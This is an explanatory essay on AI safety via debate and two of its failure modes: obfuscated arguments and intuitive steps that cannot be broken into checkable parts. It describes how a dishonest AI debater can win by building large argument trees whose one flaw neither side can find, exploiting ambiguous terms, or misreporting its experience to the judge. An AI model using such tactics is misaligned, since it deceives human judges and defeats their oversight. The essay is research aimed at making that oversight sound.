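# Obfuscated arguments and irreducible intuitive steps: two ways AI debate fails

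## How debate checks a large argument by following one path through it

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for their answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model standing in for one. Training rewards whichever debater the judge prefers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a method of alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Debate can fail in two ways. A debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion, containing a flaw that neither debater can find. The dispute can also come down to an intuitive step, a judgement that a debater makes from experience and cannot break into parts the judge can check.

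People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but they can recognise success. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this series of criticisms.

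### The game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater gains exactly what the other loses), so a debater always benefits from exposing an opponent's error.

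The debaters train by self-play, as the program AlphaZero did to learn Go. One network plays both sides over many debates, and training strengthens the moves that win. Sharing a network also keeps the sides evenly matched, because a much stronger debater might lie in ways its opponent could not refute. Human time is scarce, so a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of the debates. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

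All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie, but experimenters often assign one debater a wrong answer to see whether it can win. The honest debater argues for the correct answer, and the dishonest debater argues for an incorrect one.

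### One path through a holiday question

The paper's example is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each statement may flip the judge's opinion, the debate continues, even if the judge already feels sure, until a debater no longer expects another statement to change the verdict and resigns. The debaters do not discuss other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

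In early trials with people as debaters, this narrowing often did not happen. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, found that in free-form text the dishonest debater could ignore questions, feign misunderstanding and steer attention away from the weak part of its case. They therefore made the narrowing a rule. In recursive debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into a few subclaims that together should establish it, which is called a decomposition. The opponent objects to one subclaim, and the next round concerns only that subclaim. This repeats until the debaters reach a leaf, a subclaim that nobody splits further. The judge's decision on the leaf settles the whole debate.

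Suppose the holiday starts in ten days and the dishonest debater still recommends Bali. It argues that the climate suits the traveller, the flight is affordable, and the traveller can enter the country on the day of arrival. The honest debater challenges the third subclaim. The dishonest debater splits that subclaim in two, conceding that the traveller has no passport but claiming that an expedited one will arrive before departure. The honest debater challenges the claim about the passport's arrival, and the judge looks up the processing time. It is two weeks, so this leaf is false and the argument for Bali fails.

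The judge in this example has learned nothing about the climate or the fare, but one flaw is enough to reject the argument for Bali, because the argument fails if any one of its steps fails. When a leaf holds up, that is evidence that the rest of the argument is sound too, because a capable opponent looked for the weakest point, chose this one, and found nothing wrong. The transcript alone does not supply that evidence. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran the human experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that a debate convinces only someone who assumes good play and therefore takes the unchallenged subclaims to be true.

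The larger the argument, the more checking debate spares the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The debater making the claim states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the first debater splits that half again, and after n halvings a single number remains. For n = 30, the range holds more than a billion numbers, but the judge only has to follow thirty rounds of addition and subtraction and then check whether one number is prime.

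The 2018 paper generalises this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. An efficient algorithm H takes the place of the judge. Used alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may propose an answer x for H to check, the pair can settle questions whose answers are easy to verify once found. Adding replies and counter-replies gives a formula of the form

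∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which reads: for question q there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, that leads the judge to accept. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play settles every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy only. It locates the power of debate in the judge's ability to check one path through a tree far too large to read.

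### What the single path relies on

The opponent's choice at each split is useful only if the opponent knows which side contains the flaw. If only one leaf in the prime-counting tree is false, an opponent that guessed at each of the thirty splits would reach it about once in a billion debates. Barnes and colleagues describe the honest debater's ability to focus on the flawed part as a key requirement of the method.

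The judge cannot choose which branch of the argument to follow. Barnes gave Filan the example of someone listening to two physicists who each allege a mistake in the other's argument. The listener cannot tell which allegation to pursue, but the physicists can. Her group therefore let a debater choose the next branch by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows of a real mistake gives up points a few times, reaches the mistake and earns the points back, while a dishonest debater searching a correct argument loses points and finds nothing. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater is sure that a flaw exists but cannot say where, and so does not know which branch to choose.

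Debate also needs a judge who can assess the leaf. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate amplifies the judge's existing abilities. It would help a judge above some threshold of ability reach better verdicts than they could unaided, but would reinforce the biases of a judge below it. The paper offers the threshold as an intuition and calls for experiments with people to test it.

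The judge does not need to understand the whole argument. *AI safety via debate* imagines a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater claims that a lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. If both debaters accept the three premises, a judge who knows no category theory can still see that the conclusion follows. The objecting debater cannot then blame an earlier line, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is. The paper expects the example to leave readers uneasy, and questions whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. The method fails when the dispute narrows to an intuitive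 step that the judge lacks the experience to assess and the debaters cannot break into smaller inferences with reasonable effort.

The design of the one completed experiment in the 2018 paper nearly guaranteed both conditions. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Each program committed to a digit in advance. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. For four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could not falsify pixels, and they searched through 10,000 simulated continuations before every move, with full access to the judge. The result supports the central claim for cases where refutations are easy to find and the evidence is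 simple, so it is a poor guide to arguments in natural language.

### Factored cognition

Following one path through an argument tree helps only if the tree exists. Debate therefore depends on the hypothesis that every correct answer has some argument, perhaps an enormous one, whose individual steps a person can follow. This idea is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, from the research organisation Ought, applies the term to mechanisms that break sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought gives the example of a person who has fifteen minutes to answer a question and 100 equally able assistants, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If every assistant has 100 assistants of their own, the second layer has 10,000 people, and no one works for more than fifteen minutes.

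Iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and others developed alongside debate, uses such a structure by training a model to imitate the whole team. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares how a person divides a hard task into manageable ones with how a debate narrows to an easily verifiable claim. In the basic form of amplification, a person has to think of the useful subquestions, whereas in debate the debaters supply them and the judge only has to recognise whether the final claim holds.

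Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* (2020) that they had hoped from this that debate might verify anything for which a humanly understandable argument exists, even an argument too large for anyone to write out. That hope goes further than the hypothesis, which is only that a tree exists. A debater with limited computing power might be unable to find that tree, or to find the flaw in a rival tree that an opponent has put forward.

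### Soundness and completeness

Researchers evaluate a debate protocol, or set of rules, by two guarantees borrowed from the theory of proof systems. Completeness means that an honest debater can win when its answer is correct, and soundness means that a dishonest debater does not gain by lying. Either is trivial to obtain alone, since a judge can ensure soundness by rejecting every claim or completeness by accepting every claim.

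*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) connects these guarantees to training. For a given question, the first debater's payoff is the probability P that the judging procedure accepts its claim, and the second debater's payoff is 1 − P. If the claim is true, a working protocol gives the first debater a strategy that wins with at least some fixed probability c, whatever the second debater does. The strategy must also run within a stated time limit, which the 2018 theorem did not require. Self-play pushes debaters towards higher payoffs, so the case for training them this way depends on the true side having the higher payoff and on debaters being able to compute the moves that achieve it.

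### Two ways of knowing

Barnes and Christiano's goal for debate was to learn anything a model knows, since a model that recommends a plan may foresee consequences its supervisors would reject. As a working hypothesis, they divided knowledge by how the model acquired it. Some comes from step-by-step reasoning about implications, as in logic or computation. The rest comes from learning and generalizing from data, as when a system recognises a pattern or updates its beliefs on many observations.

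Debate can check knowledge that rests on step-by-step arguments. The count of primes is a clear example, because at each halving the debater states exactly what must be true of the parts. Barnes and Christiano thought it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows is supported by arguments like this, which are long but understandable at each step. Debate is poorly suited to knowledge generalized from data. In the interview with Filan, Barnes described a model whose only ground for a claim is a heuristic that seemed reasonable at the outset and then worked on all its training data. To check that ground, a judge would have to go back through the training data, and do so again for each new claim of this kind.

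## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw that neither debater can find

An honest debater may be certain that its opponent's conclusion is false and still have no idea which step is wrong. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making its argument very large. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem after they ran into it in debates about physics. In their description, an obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

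- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- Only a few steps are flawed, but they are enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search, such as checking steps at random, will probably miss the flaws.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The dishonest debater can't know where the flaw is either. The two debaters share a network, so if the dishonest one knew, the honest one would know too and would challenge the flaw.

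Later papers define the problem by how much computation each side needs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that takes the dishonest debater little computation but forces the honest one to solve an intractable problem to win. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently but the other cannot efficiently refute. The honest debater would find the flaw if it had unlimited time.

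When Barnes and colleagues first described the difficulty, their rules had the judge accept an argument if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it, so an obfuscated argument won. The opposite rule also fails. If the judge rejected an argument whenever the opponent claimed that it had a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat correct arguments by making that claim. Correct arguments can also be long and conjunctive (a conjunctive argument fails if any step fails), and the judge cannot check enough steps of such an argument to dismiss the claim.

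The judge sees much the same thing whether a complicated argument is correct or obfuscated. One debater says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says that the chance is too high. The steps the judge checks will all be right if the argument is correct, and almost all of them will be right if it is obfuscated.

The honest debater could overcome this problem by showing that its own argument was easy to search for flaws, because the judge could then infer that the opponent would have found any that existed. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that a flaw would have been found. The argument may be too hard to search, or the honest debater may not know whether it is. The debater may also know that a flaw would have been found, but only through an intuition formed on many examples, which it cannot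 convey to the judge in a debate.

### One false leaf among many

An example from formal logic shows how a debater can hide a flaw from itself as well as from its opponent. In the example, A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which logicians count as false only when A is true and F is false.

The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

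(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false claim is (2), and if A is false, it is (1). The honest debater can work this out, but it doesn't know whether A is true, so it doesn't know which claim to challenge.

The dishonest debater then splits each claim in two, using another pair of statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

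(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each ends in A and an implication with a true conclusion is true. The statement A ⇒ F is false, so the flaw is in (2.1) or (2.2). If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and (2.2) is true. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it leads from (2.1) to the false statement A ⇒ F.

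If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are true and the flaw is in (1.1) or (1.2). The same reasoning applies with B in place of C.

| A | Other statement | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so the honest debater has no reason to prefer one leaf over another.

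The dishonest debater claims B ⇒ A rather than B because B ⇒ A is true whenever A is true, even if B is false. B alone would be false half the time, which would add a second flaw. Splitting a true claim this way always gives two true claims, and splitting a false claim gives one true and one false. If the original claim is false, exactly one leaf is false however often the debater repeats the split.

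After ten levels of splitting there are 1,024 leaves, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. After twenty levels there are more than a million leaves, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Because a debate follows only one path, each new level requires just one more round from the dishonest debater but doubles the number of leaves to search. The honest debater's best estimate is that any given leaf at depth ten has a 99.9% chance of being true, while the dishonest debater says that it is certainly true.

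The construction works only if the dishonest debater can supply statements that neither side can settle. If the honest debater could settle the statement used at each split, it would find the false leaf after ten answers.

### The RSA-2048 example

Factoring large numbers provides statements of this kind. RSA-2048 is a very large number with two prime factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest debater says that it has none. It picks a number X such that the following two claims seem equally likely, and argues:

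(1) RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.

(2) RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If it always knew which side of X to challenge, it could keep narrowing the range until only a factor remained, and so factor RSA-2048. Without this knowledge, the debaters keep splitting claims until they reach one that says some narrow range contains no factor. The judge can check that claim by division and will almost certainly find it true.

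The honest debater points out that RSA-2048 fails a primality test, which determines whether a number is prime without finding its factors. To justify the test, the honest debater offers a proof in two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime. The dishonest debater replies that one of these steps must be wrong, though it cannot tell which.

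Both debaters now make the same complaint. Expanding either argument leads to a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. To tell the arguments apart reliably, the judge has to check enough steps of the honest proof to be confident that none is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano say that this example probably wouldn't defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, and as Barnes told Filan, finding a mistake in it would clearly be much easier than finding the factors. The honest debater could explain this to the judge. Then if the dishonest debater couldn't find a mistake, that would be good evidence that the proof is sound, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be no evidence that none exists. The judge could also reject any argument that depends on a problem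 known to be intractable. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases in which the judge can't see this kind of difference, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

An earlier example by Barnes and colleagues is less obviously artificial. The debaters have to count how many numbers in a large range have some property. They know the exact total for the whole range, but they can count exactly only within short intervals and have to estimate anything longer. The dishonest debater claims a total that is slightly too high. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then raises both figures equally so that they add up to the false total. The honest debater has only the same rough estimates, so it must guess which half to challenge. Each guess leaves about half of the excess in the other half. If the total is too high by eight and the range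 contains 1,024 short intervals, a debate that reaches one of these by guessing will find an error less than 1% of the time. Neither debater knows which half-count is false, whereas in the debate about the number of primes the opponent always knew.

### The physics debates

*AI safety via debate* had already noted that the best play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then observed that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest argument.

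The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers looked for questions that debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong. They dropped a question about slinkies because nobody could explain the behaviour, although there were videos of it. They did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was having seen something happen.

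The debaters were the researchers, their colleagues and paid contractors, all of whom knew more physics than the judges. The judges were workers from online platforms. Many were careless or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The test was meant to select judges who could follow an argument but could not solve the problem alone. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The early free-text format fell short even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate.

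The researchers then changed the rules to address each problem they found. Recursive debate limited evasion, and the small payment for choosing a branch stopped the dishonest debater from returning to the same question endlessly. Sometimes every claim in a dishonest argument was true but the overall impression was misleading, so a new rule let the honest debater challenge whether the claims supported the answer. The judge also began choosing the better of two answers instead of ruling on whether a claim was true, because that often depended on definitions.

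Ambiguity needed a more elaborate solution. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

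A rule called cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't choose its meaning to suit what came later. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. People can't be copied, so the researchers proposed two substitutes for human debates. The debaters could go back and replay a debate after a surprising answer, or a teammate who had read only the earlier part could answer the question.

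Two further changes concerned probabilities. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by giving its real probabilities. They also let a debater make its answer to one question depend on the answer to another, so it could say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, B must be false.

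Under these rules, the honest debater could state exactly how much it knew about an obfuscated argument but still could not find the flaw. Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure. It seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

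A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would then be weighing two large arguments against each other. In subjects the judge did not understand, they expected this to work less well than deciding a narrow dispute.

Barnes and Christiano then wrote out obfuscated argument trees for three problems, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, dishonest answers to a set of subquestions appeared to support the dishonest answer above them. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early splits they could not tell which half contained it. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such a tree for every physics question they had studied. The general method in natural language is to support a false answer with plausible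 subclaims whose truth neither debater can determine, and to repeat this at each level.

They also looked for a feature that distinguishes these trees from honest arguments. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how the debater came to its belief, but an honest argument may not either, because the honest debater may have used shortcuts that it now has to justify or replace with longer reasoning. Length does not distinguish them either. When they began to write out trees for correct answers, one already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost at one node of the iceberg tree, and would have had to go back and rebuild that part to cover gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air.

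In the tree with about 30 nodes, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Such small differences matter in an argument that needs every step to be right. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore reject a correct argument while almost agreeing with every step. To side with the honest debater at these leaves, the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

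The evidence is weaker than later accounts sometimes suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and take this as a sign that debaters may tend towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious when she spoke to Filan. She said her group had not robustly shown by experiment that a debater could obfuscate in this way. They had written a number of such arguments, reviewed them, and judged that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think that this should necessarily convince other people. A reader of the post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the trees, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates show that capable people can get stuck in this way, but not how often it would happen or whether training would lead AI debaters to obfuscate.

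### What debate can still check

Cross-examination extended the 2018 theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The extended result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have this, but they hoped a model could use learned shortcuts to work through such large arguments.

They came to think this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it with an efficient algorithm that may use random choices. For debate, this means the whole argument has to be short enough for a debater to write down.

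The limit exists because the honest debater can't say where to look, so the judge has to check enough steps to be confident that none of them is wrong. If there is enough computing power for that, a debate along a single path has no advantage, because both debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

A reader of the post suggested a similar procedure in which each debater first writes a detailed argument and the opponent then quotes passages that contradict each other or lack support. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice, but would take time proportional to the argument's length.

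Writing everything out can take a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a computer program. In an ordinary recursive debate, a second system might question one function, and the two would narrow their dispute to a single fact about a software library. The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 avoids obfuscation by not using recursion, so here it would require documentation that explains how and why every piece of the code works and answers every plausible criticism in advance.

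Random checks can still expose a false argument if it is small, or if it could reach a false conclusion only through many flawed steps. They don't work against a claim that depends on every step. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that counts as justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. A debater says that 50 of 99 papers meet this standard. One bad paper among the 50 would reverse the majority, so the opponent has to check all of them. An argument like this lacks stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the verdict. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, depends on arguments being stable.

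Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because a decomposition may contain questions that the model cannot answer. A comment on Barnes and Christiano's post noted that telling such a decomposition from a good one sometimes requires unpacking the entire tree.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or robust enough for debate to check. One reason, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), is that an argument that is short in terms an AI system can judge may become far too long to write out if a person must be able to judge every step. Human experts face the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts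 allow a much shorter argument, but the expert may trust those concepts from long experience and have no derivation from simpler principles to give the judge.

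## Intuitive steps: a judgement that cannot be broken into checkable parts

Physicists can often solve the same problem in two ways, by working out the forces on each object or by comparing the energy of the whole system at two moments. Barnes described to Filan a debate that depends on this choice. One debater says that an energy argument is more likely than a forces argument to give the right answer to the problem. It has no logical argument for this, only its experience that energy worked better on the many problems it has tried. The opponent says that it has also tried many problems and that forces worked better.

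The disputed step is one sentence long, and everyone can see it. The first debater may be right and have good grounds for its claim, because its method has worked more often. In that case, if the debaters are copies of one network, the opponent has the same experience and is misreporting it. But a judge who has never worked through such problems has only two contradictory reports and nothing to check them against.

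When the mistake is in an intuitive step, the honest debater knows which branch to pursue, unlike in an obfuscated argument. It can give up part of its score to choose that branch, but the judge doesn't see the mistake when the debate reaches it. A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities can't help either, because the judge would have to know the right answer to apply it.

This is an intuitive step, one that a debater can assess from experience but cannot, with reasonable effort, break into steps the judge can check. Whether a step is intuitive depends on the judge as well as the debater. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because energy arguments are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable.

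### What an expert can point out

Some claims of this kind may be easier to convey than Barnes's example suggests. Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition* (2019) considers two physics problems about inclined planes. A novice thinks they are alike because both involve a slope. An expert sees that one calls for Newton's laws of motion and the other for the conservation of energy. Chudnoff draws on research by the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues, who found that experts think of physics problems in terms of underlying principles and novices in terms of surface features. Chudnoff argues that if the expert points out the relevant features, the novice can come to see the difference without becoming an expert.

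Barnes's example is therefore an intuitive step only if the debater can't name those features. The debater may be able to explain that the question is only about the speed at the bottom of a frictionless slope, which an energy argument gives directly, and the judge may be able to follow that. But the judge has a harder task than Chudnoff's novice, because the opposing debater is pointing out other features and drawing the opposite conclusion, so pointing out features helps only if the judge can tell which ones matter.

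Chudnoff contrasts the physics case with birdwatching. A novice sees a bird with an orange breast and a greyish back, while an expert sees an American robin. The expert can point out the white spots around the eyes and the white patch on the belly, and a novice who knows the markings of robins will agree. In Chudnoff's view, the bird still doesn't look like a robin to the novice, because that takes repeated experience. But a debate judge only needs to agree with the identification, not see the bird as the expert does. The judge can compare each marking with a field guide, so the identification isn't an intuitive step.

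Chudnoff also rejects the common definition of intuition as fast, automatic thinking, because people reach some intuitions only through deliberate effort. Speed doesn't determine whether a debater can break a judgement into checkable parts either. A debater may be able to justify an instant judgement in three lines but have no argument the judge can check for one that took an hour of thought.

### Rejecting true intuitions and accepting false ones

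A judge who can't assess an intuitive step may demand a checkable argument for every claim. An honest debater whose true claim rests only on experience then loses, so the protocol lacks completeness. If the judge instead takes reports of experience at face value, a dishonest debater can win by inventing some, and the protocol lacks soundness.

Either policy also affects what the debaters learn. If the judge in effect chooses at random, each side wins half the time and training does not favour the true answer. If the judge leans towards forces, perhaps because school physics began with them, the debaters will learn to recommend forces whether or not that is the better method. Their agreement would look like knowledge but would only reflect the judge's habit.

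Paul Christiano's *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) describes the harm each error can do outside a debate. Suppose a model predicts, by intuition, that a business plan will make a lot of money. Users who don't trust the model may fall behind competitors who do. Users who trust it may lose the ability to oversee it except by looking at the results. Christiano regards overseeing a model only by its results as a classic route to disaster, because people can't measure everything they care about, and a system they judge only by measured results tends to corrupt the measurements.

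The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but the judge would need to know whether the debater's experience met those conditions.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

In the strictest sense, a step is irreducible if no number of smaller claims that the judge can check would establish it. This is hard to show for any real claim, because even if an expert or a whole field fails to find a decomposition, someone else may still find one later.

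A step can also be irreducible in practice because its decomposition is too long. The claim that energy works better rests on a record of past problems and how each method did on them. If the record held 100,000 problems and each took ten minutes to check, the judge would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Debate is meant to spare the judge that work, but it can do so only if the debaters remember the record, and a network that has learned a rule from data has usually not kept the data.

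In other cases a decomposition exists, and may even be short, but the expert can't produce it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, but a physicist who has never ridden a bicycle could work out the mechanics.

Barnes thought that AI debaters might do better than people here. She suggested to Filan that people may discard their reasoning after using it because keeping it has never been very useful to them. Debate rewards a model for explaining itself convincingly, so its reasoning might become more transparent to both the model and the judge. This was a hope, and she had no experiment to support it.

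These cases look the same to the judge, so the definition of an intuitive step covers them all, but they have different remedies. If an argument exists but an expert couldn't produce it, a more capable debater might find it. If the decomposition is too long, someone has to shorten it or give the judge its result in another form. If no decomposition exists, only a judge with the relevant ability can evaluate the step.

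To check an AI system's judgement in parts, a judge needs steps that establish that the answer is true. A neural network's additions and multiplications are not such steps, because checking them one by one would only establish that the network gives this answer.

### Ramanujan and the street of houses

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for solving problems in sudden flashes of insight. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah cited him as a reason to doubt factored cognition. Ramanujan's accounts of how he found his answers did not sound to Shah like a process anyone could split into parts.

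Shah had in mind a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers below a certain house, x, have the same sum as those above it. The task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems. He explained that he knew on hearing the puzzle that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to him.

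The answer nevertheless has a short decomposition. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and the numbers to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

and multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

Mathematicians call this a Pell equation, and they have a standard way of solving it with the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

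√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting the fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation, with 2n + 1 as the numerator and 2x as the denominator. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. A judge who understands none of this can still check the answer by addition, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706.

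Ramanujan's flash of insight may also be less mysterious than the story suggests. One mathematically trained reader argued that an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once. The reader also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

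Shah suggested two ways in which factored cognition might cope with such cases. An enormous tree of people could try a great many possibilities. It could also discover intuitions, trust them because they work in practice, and apply them to new problems. Buck Shlegeris, the other guest, objected to the first suggestion. He said that iterated amplification trains a model to match the output of an exponentially large team, which can work only if the same output can be reached much more quickly than by exponential search. Shah replied that when someone solves a problem very quickly, a quicker way must exist, but he left open whether training would find it. Shlegeris put the chance that factored cognition would basically work out at 30 to 50%. Shah said that after a day's thought he might give any figure between 20 and 80%.

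Their exchange is about finding answers, but a debate judge only has to check them. Alex Zhu drew this distinction in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised tree in which a person puts subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. Zhu asked whether such a tree could know everything known by an AI theorem-prover that reasoned like Ramanujan. Zhu accepted that explicit verbal reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's work, since mathematicians have proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 results. But Zhu doubted that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them, because as far as Zhu knew, no later mathematician had reasoned in the same style.

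Ramanujan's proved results are therefore no obstacle to debate, because the debaters can supply the proof. The difficulty arises before a proof is found, which may take a long time. As late as 2011 and 2012, researchers were still discovering that passing remarks in his writings were deep results in number theory. A debater who was sure of such a result but had no proof could offer the judge only a record of having been right before. Ramanujan is an example of an expert who didn't supply a decomposition that existed, so he doesn't show that some truths have none.

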